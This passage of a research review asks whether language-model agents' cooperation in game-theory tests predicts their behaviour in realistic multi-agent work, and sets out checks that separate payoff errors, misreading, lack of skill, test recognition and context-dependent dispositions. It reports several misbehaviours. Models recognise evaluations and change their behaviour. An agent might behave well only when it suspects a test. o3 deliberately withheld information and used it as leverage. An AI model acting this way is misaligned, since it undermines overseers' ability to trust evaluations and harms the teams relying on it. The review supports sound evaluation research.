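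A player who cut its withdrawal from 6 to 5 while the others stayed at 6 would lower its group's output to about 46 and lose the reward. Everyone withdrawing 6 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone withdrawing nothing. That makes O-Ring closer to the Stag Hunt than to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The models did much better in some games than in others. In the weakest-link game, 64% of results were close to the best outcome for everyone, compared with 0.5% in the common pool game. Some details of the games seem to be left over from a version with eight players. The published prompt for the public goods game describes a group of eight, although the groups had five members, which would make giving look less worthwhile than it was.

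### Four teams with one budget

For the second part, Kumar and colleagues created four kinds of data with known answers: animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and resource maps like those made for minerals. Four teams worked in sequence on the data, the model, the evaluation and the writing. Each team had two or three agents, and every agent ran on the same language model. The agents could write code, exchange files and messages, and ask another team to redo its work.

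All four teams paid for their text from one budget of between $0.50 and $10. The agents received a warning to finish concisely when 30% of the budget was left, and had to wrap up immediately when 15% was left. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the researchers rescaled each score to between 0 and 1. They collected 17,388 runs across 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

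The next table shows how behaviour in each game related to the scores. Each number is the expected change in a score for a model one standard deviation higher on that measure, with the other measures held constant. Only the number marked with an asterisk has a 95% interval that includes zero.

| Measure from the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
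| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Common pool with sanctions: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: amount given | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: amount withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: amount given to the group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The analysis also controlled for each model's size, whether it was a reasoning variant, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics. Behaviour in the games therefore provides some information that those measures of ability do not. For comparison, a model one standard deviation better at following instructions scored 0.084 higher on quality and 0.057 higher on completeness.

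### Did the more cooperative models write better reports?

Only O-Ring withdrawal is associated with all three scores in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues interpret high withdrawal as a failure to conserve a shared resource, which would matter in a project with a shared budget. But withdrawing less than 6 also makes the O-Ring project fail, so withdrawing little isn't always cooperative. Their interpretation holds only if most models withdrew more than they needed.

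The other games don't show a general benefit from cooperation. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but less complete ones. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

The two largest numbers in the table, +0.651 and −0.520, come from two versions of the same game. A model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other, and for a model one standard deviation above average in both, the two effects on quality largely cancel out, leaving +0.131. The large numbers mostly reflect models that behaved differently once punishment was possible. As a check, Kumar and colleagues estimated game behaviour separately from the science results, and these two numbers shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, while the O-Ring results barely changed.

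A habit of choosing high numbers could explain part of the pattern. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose almost the maximum in three games. They took nearly everything from the common pool, put nearly full effort into the weakest link, and gave around 9 tokens a round in the collective risk game, where 1 was enough. A model with this habit would look selfish in the first game and generous in the other two. It might also withdraw too much in O-Ring and write poor reports because it doesn't adapt to the task. The controls for ability should remove some of this effect, but none of them measures skill with tools, which the science project required and the games didn't.

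The intervals are also probably too narrow. A model's game scores are the same in all its science runs, so there are only 41 cases for comparing game behaviour with reports, and the analysis fits eleven characteristics of the models to them. The published formula has no term for other differences between models, so it counts the roughly 85 conditions an average model went through as separate evidence. Kumar and colleagues also didn't try to predict the reports of a model they had left out of the analysis, which would have been the most direct test of whether a company could use the games for screening.

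The main attraction of such screening is that it saves time and tokens. Kumar and colleagues report that, at the median, it takes 67 times less time and 38 times fewer tokens. Their detailed timings suggest a smaller time saving of about seven times, since all six games take 1.5 minutes and one science run takes 10.4 minutes. They recommend repeating the games around 20 times, which takes about as long as three science runs. A company with one job in mind might learn more from trying that job three times, while one that expects many different jobs could reuse the game results.

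### A different game at the top

The science project doesn't reproduce the payoffs of any of the six games. Its agents have no private scores and share the goal of finishing a report, and the project fails for everyone if the money runs out. An agent can waste the budget but gains nothing by exploiting the others, so the project tests teamwork rather than behaviour in a social dilemma.

Kumar and colleagues asked whether one kind of behaviour predicts another. They changed the incentives along with everything else, whereas a complexity ladder keeps the incentives the same. A positive result would be impressive, since it would mean that a game measures something useful even where the payoffs are different. But a failed prediction would be hard to interpret, because even an agent with stable dispositions may behave differently when the incentives change.

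Kumar and colleagues also prompted some agents to think about what the other players believed and intended, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In the games, this moved play 0.035 closer to the best outcome for everyone, on a scale where 1 is the distance from that outcome to the selfish equilibrium. In the science project, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. It also made no significant difference to how the teams passed files to one another.

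So a prompt that improves play in games may do little for the work the games are supposed to predict, even if the games rank the models usefully. But the prompt's effect in the games was small, and a stronger intervention might have carried over better.

The words agents used in team discussions were not a useful sign of which models were cooperative. Kumar and colleagues counted 207 cooperative and self-interested terms in the discussions and found no significant link between a model's choice of words and how close it had come to the best outcome in the games.

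### Agents that rate their partners

Another intervention did help in both settings. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), agents rated their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits after each interaction. Four traits, such as trustworthiness, concern warmth, and four, such as reliability, concern competence. The agents kept the ratings with a short note of the evidence and consulted them before their next move.

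The researchers first tried this in 50-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The agent, Qwen3-8B, played against a scripted partner with fixed probabilities of cooperating and of successfully carrying out its choice. With ratings, the gap between the agent's earnings and those of the best strategy fell from 65% to 15% in the Stag Hunt and from 135% to 78% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

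The agents then worked on four tasks from a benchmark called MultiAgentBench: writing code, drafting a research proposal, bargaining, and playing Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The abstract sums up the results as a 45% to 77% reduction in lost payoff in the games and a 3% to 29% improvement in performance on the richer tasks. (The figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma imply a reduction of 42%, which is the number in the paper's introduction.)

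The benefit shrank, but the amount depends on the measure. The two ranges can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of a loss that disappeared and the second is the increase in a score. The Stag Hunt agent went from earning 35% of the best possible payoff to earning 85%, an increase of 143%. In Werewolf, Qwen's score rose from 43.28 to 55.75, an increase of 29%. If 100 is the highest achievable score, that closed 22% of the gap to the maximum, compared with 77% in the Stag Hunt.

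The range of 3% to 29% also leaves out some disappointing results. When GPT-4o mini wrote the ratings, Qwen's bargaining score fell from 59.11 to 55.74. GPT-4o mini tended to rate everyone favourably, which gave the agents little to act on. Qwen's ratings distinguished more clearly between partners and usually helped both models.

Abdurahman and colleagues tested only two small models, so their results can't show whether games rank models correctly. Higher earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma also don't necessarily mean more cooperation, since an agent that judges its partner more accurately may earn more by defecting more often.

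### People inside and outside the laboratory

Economists have been comparing people's behaviour in games and in everyday life for much longer. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argued that choices depend on more than money. Some of their reasons, such as scrutiny by experimenters, are also List's reasons for the gap between laboratory and field results. They also pointed to the lack of real anonymity, the different stakes, and the limits on players' options and time. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, they expected laboratory games to make people look more altruistic than they are when more money is involved, because the sums in the games are usually small.

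Other researchers are more optimistic. In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand proposed that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a tendency to cooperate that is stable over time and across settings. Data from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States later supported the idea.

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 participants in London play games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. On another day, each participant encountered one of five staged situations when leaving the laboratory. Someone asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

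People were fairly consistent across the games. Two thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were statistically significant, and some were above 0.4. But of 48 correlations between a game decision and behaviour outside the games, only one was significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. A tendency that shows up across several games may therefore fail to predict behaviour outside them, such as whether someone will carry a box.

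The study could easily have missed weak relationships, because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) cites a later analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that combined many studies. In that analysis, 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. At that average, behaviour in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour outside it.

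The correlations in human studies may be low partly because researchers usually observe each person only once or twice. Whether someone stops to help can depend on whether they are late for a train. Suppose people's underlying generosity in games and in everyday encounters has a correlation of 0.5, but stable differences between people account for only half of the variation in a single game and a fifth of the variation in a single encounter. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.16. Researchers can give a language model the same test hundreds of times and average out most of this noise, so correlations should be higher than those economists find with people. A correlation of 0.14 between such averages would be stronger evidence that a game predicts poorly than the same figure in a human study.

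### Making a game more like a donation

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to build a game that would better predict behaviour outside the lab. They started with the dictator game, in which people can give money to a stranger, and added features of a real charity collection one at a time. A few days after playing, participants attended another session, left with €15 in cash, and met a charity collector in a university square.

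| Game | What it adds | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard dictator game | Nothing yet | 0.21 |
| 2. Charity | A charity receives the money instead of another participant | About 0.18 |
| 3. Earned money | Participants first earn the money by typing in sequences of characters | About 0.58 |
| 4. Face to face | A collector with a bucket asks for the donation at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

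Replacing the stranger with a charity didn't improve prediction, even though it seems more realistic. People gave more, €2.24 on average instead of €1.38, but many of these givers later gave the collector nothing. Making people earn the money produced nearly all of the improvement. The last step added only 0.07, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each experiment. Wang and Navarro-Martinez added the features in only one order, so earned money might have helped less if the recipient had still been another student.

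The fourth game and the real collection measure almost the same act. In both, a woman with a bucket asks people leaving a session to give money to a charity, in nearly the same words. People may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had done a few days earlier. Control groups who hadn't played the games gave similar amounts in the square, so playing didn't change average generosity, but it could still have made individuals more consistent.

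A few weeks later, the same participants received an email about volunteering for charities. The more realistic games were no better than the standard one at predicting who would look into volunteering. The added features had improved the game's predictions of behaviour in one situation, but not of generosity in general. Likewise, a language simulation of a fruit market might predict behaviour in fruit markets very well but predict behaviour in a software team no better than a payoff table does.

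### Chicken with robot cars

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, varied realism while keeping the task almost the same. They had 120 pairs of people play Chicken by driving towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Half the pairs controlled virtual cars, and the rest controlled palm-sized robot cars in a physical model landscape. Everyone drove through a web browser and saw the road through a camera on the car. The two versions looked and handled much alike, so the main difference was that people knew whether the cars were real.

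Drivers earned more the sooner they reached the far end. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and a driver who crashed and didn't reach the end earned nothing that round. If an unobstructed trip is worth $1.20 and swerving costs 40 cents, drivers who both swerve every time earn 80 cents each per round, while drivers who take turns average $1. Alternating is therefore the best joint plan, unlike in the version of Chicken at the start of this report, and the researchers counted how often pairs did it.

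Half of the pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" while driving. The table shows the results for pairs who steered for themselves.

| | Virtual cars | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, without messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Taking turns, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |
| Crashes, without messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |

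Physical cars reduced crashes whether or not the drivers could send messages, but they increased turn-taking only when the drivers could. Without messages, they reduced it by more than two thirds. Shirado and colleagues found that people with physical cars waited longer before swerving, which gave the other driver less time to notice the concession and carry straight on. Messages helped make up for this, and people with physical cars used them more after one driver had given way in the previous round. Each percentage comes from only 15 pairs, so a few pairs who settled into a routine could account for much of any difference.

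Some cars also had an assistant that steered around an oncoming car at the last moment. With it, nobody took turns in any version of the experiment. Purely self-interested driving rose from 19.4% to 66.6%, partly because the measure didn't count automatic swerves as concessions.

The assistant had also changed the game's incentives. Once it prevented most crashes, a driver could do best by going straight whatever the other driver did, so drivers had little reason to give way or communicate. They may have been as considerate as before, but the situation no longer required them to be.

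The result for messages shows that the order of a ladder's steps matters. Researchers would have concluded that realism discourages turn-taking if they had introduced physical cars first, but that it encourages it if they had introduced messages first.

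## What a change in behaviour between levels means

Suppose an agent, H, cooperates in 90% of games when it plays from the payoff table and in 30% when it plays in the apple market, the language simulation with the same payoffs. (These rates are invented.) At least five things could explain the drop:

1. The payoffs changed, so the market isn't the game the researchers meant to build.
2. The agent misread the payoffs.
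3. The agent tried to cooperate but couldn't manage it.
4. The agent recognised one version as a test and behaved differently because of that.
5. The agent's disposition depends on context, and it is less willing to cooperate in a market than in an abstract game.

A company choosing a purchasing agent would care a lot whether the agent behaved worse at one level because it lacked skill or because it did not suspect a test there. A lack of skill, such as clumsy packing, may disappear with the next model, but an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test may start cheating once it is at work.

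### A check for each explanation

To find out whether the payoffs changed, researchers can build the market's empirical payoff matrix from scripted traders that always pack either good apples or rotten ones. If the payoffs are unchanged, R, S, T and P should be 3, 0, 5 and 1. If the good apples are at a more distant stall and the extra walk takes 1.5 points off a trader's score, the scripts would instead earn 1.5, −1.5, 5 and 1. Cheating an honest partner would then gain a trader 3.5 points instead of 2, and two traders who took turns cheating each other would average 1.75, more than the 1.5 from steady cooperation. Similar measurements in the gridworld Stag Hunt showed that lower payoffs alone couldn't explain why the agents turned to foraging.

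Scripted traders also need dialogue. Human reviewers working with Gu and colleagues found an opponent realistic in only 13 of 30 games when a program controlled everything it did, but in 29 of 30 when the program made only the key moves and a language model handled the rest.

Comprehension questions can show whether the agent misread the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one, and every model answered all the comprehension questions correctly. But an agent that passes a quiz at the start may lose track of the payoffs during a long negotiation. Researchers can copy the conversation just before the agent packs its crate and quiz the agent in the copy, so that the questions don't influence the game.

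To test ability, researchers can tell the agent to cooperate and count how often it succeeds. They should name the goal but not the method, because step-by-step directions would supply the skill being tested. Suppose that H, when told to cooperate, always succeeds in the payoff table but sends enough good apples in only 70% of market games. If it tried to cooperate as often in the market as in the table, its cooperation rate in the market would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Poor execution would then explain 27 points of the 60-point drop, and the other 33 would need another explanation.

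To test whether H recognises an evaluation, we need at least two variants of each level, one with more signs of an evaluation and one with fewer. If H cooperates more in the table because the table looks like a test, telling H that the market is also a test should narrow the gap.

If H's disposition depends on context, its behaviour should change with the feature responsible. For example, if bargaining makes H less cooperative, adding a conversation to the payoff table should lower its cooperation there, and removing the conversation from the market should raise it.

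Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, ran a check of this kind in a simulated company where agents arrange work for employees. One employee, Alice, privately wants to avoid working with another, Bob, and a colleague has asked to meet her at the same time as Bob's first project meeting. In 28 of 70 runs, Alice's agent cited the clash as a reason not to join Bob's project. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agent joined the project in all 62 runs and nearly always declined the colleague's meeting or asked to move it. The clash wasn't the agent's real reason, so researchers can't replace this check by asking an agent to explain itself.

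Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of team size, mix of expertise and type of goal, using three simulation programs and one language model. The type of goal had the clearest effect on the simulated teams' behaviour, while the effect of team size depended on the program.

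The table below shows what researchers should find in the apple market if only one of the explanations is true.

| Explanation | Scripted traders' payoffs | Questions about payoffs | Told to cooperate | More or fewer signs of a test | One feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs changed | Differ from the table | Correct for the market as built | Succeeds | No effect | Matters only if it alters the payoffs |
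| Agent misread them | Match | Wrong | Succeeds | No effect | Clearer payoffs restore cooperation |
| Agent couldn't cooperate | Match | Correct | Often fails | No effect | Easier actions restore cooperation |
| Agent recognised a test | Match | Correct | Succeeds | Cooperation changes | Matters only if it makes the test easier or harder to spot |
| Disposition depends on context | Match | Correct | Succeeds | No effect | Has a similar effect in the table and the market |

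Real cases will often be mixtures. Starting with the scripted traders makes sense because they take little compute to run, and the other results are hard to interpret if the payoffs are wrong.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated inability from unwillingness in a setting without a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A public directory showed which agent held each piece. Agents that shared a piece kept their own copy, and sharing didn't affect their earnings. All had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

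To find the best possible result, the researchers also ran scripted agents that asked for everything they needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task. A task takes these agents two rounds, so in 20 rounds they should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks, and they averaged 204. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 103, or 50% as many, and the more capable o3 completed 34, or 17%.

Agents could score badly because they refused to share, or because they were poor at asking for information and submitting finished tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication at a time. In one condition, a program requested every missing piece and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows the results as a percentage of what the scripted agents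 achieved. The last column shows how many of the agents' logged thoughts mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Thoughts about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
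| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking, so it did well only when a program made the requests. o3 did well only when a program did the sharing. Its thoughts suggest that it often withheld information on purpose and held some pieces back to trade. When the researchers gave it a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared, its output rose from 34 tasks to 100. Even moderate withholding can cause long delays. o3 answered about 60% of requests, and at that rate an agent that needs four pieces from others will get all four on the first attempt only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

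The case against o3-mini is weaker. Yadav and colleagues attribute its failures to withholding too, because it reached only 17% with automated requests. But it reached 50% when it had to make the requests itself, and there's no obvious reason why automating them would make it withhold more. Almost none of its thoughts mentioned withholding. With automated requests, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information for, compared with 95% normally, which withholding can't explain. It may have received more requests than it could handle. When the answers were automated, it no longer had to handle requests and could no longer withhold, so the 92% it reached doesn't show that it could have handled them itself.

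The remedies were also less specific than intended. Yadav and colleagues expected explicit instructions (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) to help agents that lacked skill, and the bonus to help unwilling ones. Yet GPT-5 mini, which they class as unwilling, improved by 99% with the instructions and 75% with the bonus. The instructions tell agents to share and also explain how to do the task, so they could fix either problem.

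These models are no longer current, but researchers could use the same method in the apple market. After H announced which apples it wanted to send, a program could fetch and pack them. If H then cooperated much more often, it had probably been having trouble carrying out its decisions.

### Does the agent know it is a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asking which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, so current models may score higher still. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not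 consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. Cobben and colleagues found almost no mention of being tested in the reasoning they searched, but this is only weak evidence that their models hadn't noticed.

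Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers, for almost all the models tested. A mistaken belief about being tested can also matter. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report about agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while they were acting on the real internet with real people.

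The effect varies between models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeats Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears everyone else misjudge the length of a line in an obvious way. Three models ignored the group when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time, while two Llama models still almost never did. Bose acknowledges that the name itself may have worked as an instruction to conform.

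A model's behaviour may also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 43% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 80% when it suspected a test of its safety. Some requests may have both raised more suspicion and deserved refusal more, so these rates don't show that suspicion caused the refusals. Still, an agent might behave differently at two levels if a payoff table looks to it like a test of strategy and an apple market looks like a test of honesty.

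Test recognition is a particular problem for complexity ladders because a change in realism can also change how easily an agent recognises the test. Suppose an agent cooperates in 90% of games when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't, whatever the level. If it suspects a test in 90% of payoff-table games but only 30% of market games, it will cooperate in 83% of the table games and 41% of the market games. Researchers might blame the story or the conversation for the 42-point drop, even though making the test as obvious in the market as in the table would remove the drop without changing either.

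Researchers can't assume that the more realistic level is harder to recognise as a test. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion between agents, relied on realistic, interactive scenarios to keep evaluation awareness low, but didn't measure it. Yet Li and colleagues report that, in an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, models were better at recognising tests in agentic settings, with a top score of 0.95 compared with 0.83 overall. A long simulation gives an agent more chances to notice something implausible.

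Researchers should therefore measure recognition at every level, for instance by questioning a copy of the agent after each game. They should also run both the table and the market with and without an announcement that the game is a test. If the announcement raises H's cooperation in the market to its rate in the table, recognition probably explains most of the gap. If the gap stays the same, recognition is a less likely cause.

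Researchers have no equally simple way to convince an agent that the market is real. An agent that recognises all the levels as tests could also behave the same way at every level and differently in deployment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

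### Could any result count against a stable disposition?

Someone convinced that H is cooperative could use these explanations to dismiss any bad result. They could say that the payoffs were wrong, or that H misread them, made mistakes in the packing or realised it was being tested. If none of those explanations worked, they could make an exception for fruit markets. Defended this way, the claim that H is cooperative would be compatible with every possible result, so it couldn't help anyone predict what H will do.

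Running several checks makes such excuses easier to find by chance. If each of five independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

Researchers should fix their predictions in advance, as with any test of persistence. They might require that the scripted payoffs be within 0.2 points of the table, that H answer 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and succeed in 95% of games when told to cooperate, and that announcing a test change its cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. If these conditions hold and H still cooperates at least 20 percentage points less often in the market, they would have to give up the claim that its cooperation rate carries over. They could still propose that H's disposition depends on context, but that is a new claim and needs its own prediction, such as that adding a conversation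 to the payoff table will lower cooperation by at least 20 percentage points.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) shows why the threshold for a meaningful change should be set in advance. The researchers retold a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions, but the share of free-riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69% to 46%. The paper concludes that the story didn't significantly alter the models' core behaviour. Someone who had expected the story to matter could cite the drop among o1-mini agents as evidence that it did.

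Researchers who fix a prediction in advance can still change their minds, but others can see what they changed. Bose chose the measurements before seeing the results, including a single score for how closely a model's behaviour matched people's. Afterwards, Bose dropped the score because it couldn't distinguish very different effects, and published the original plan, including the abandoned scoring rule.

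Researchers should run the same checks when the result is welcome. If H had cooperated 90% of the time at both levels, few people would have asked whether a mistake in the market had made cheating less profitable.

Fixing predictions in advance works best for payoffs, comprehension and ability, because researchers can set a pass mark and see whether the agent reaches it. It works less well for evaluation awareness, which an agent may not reveal. Researchers can then make a narrower claim, for example that H cooperates less in the market than in the table even when they announce that both are tests. This claim is less informative about how H would behave at work, but an experiment could disprove it.
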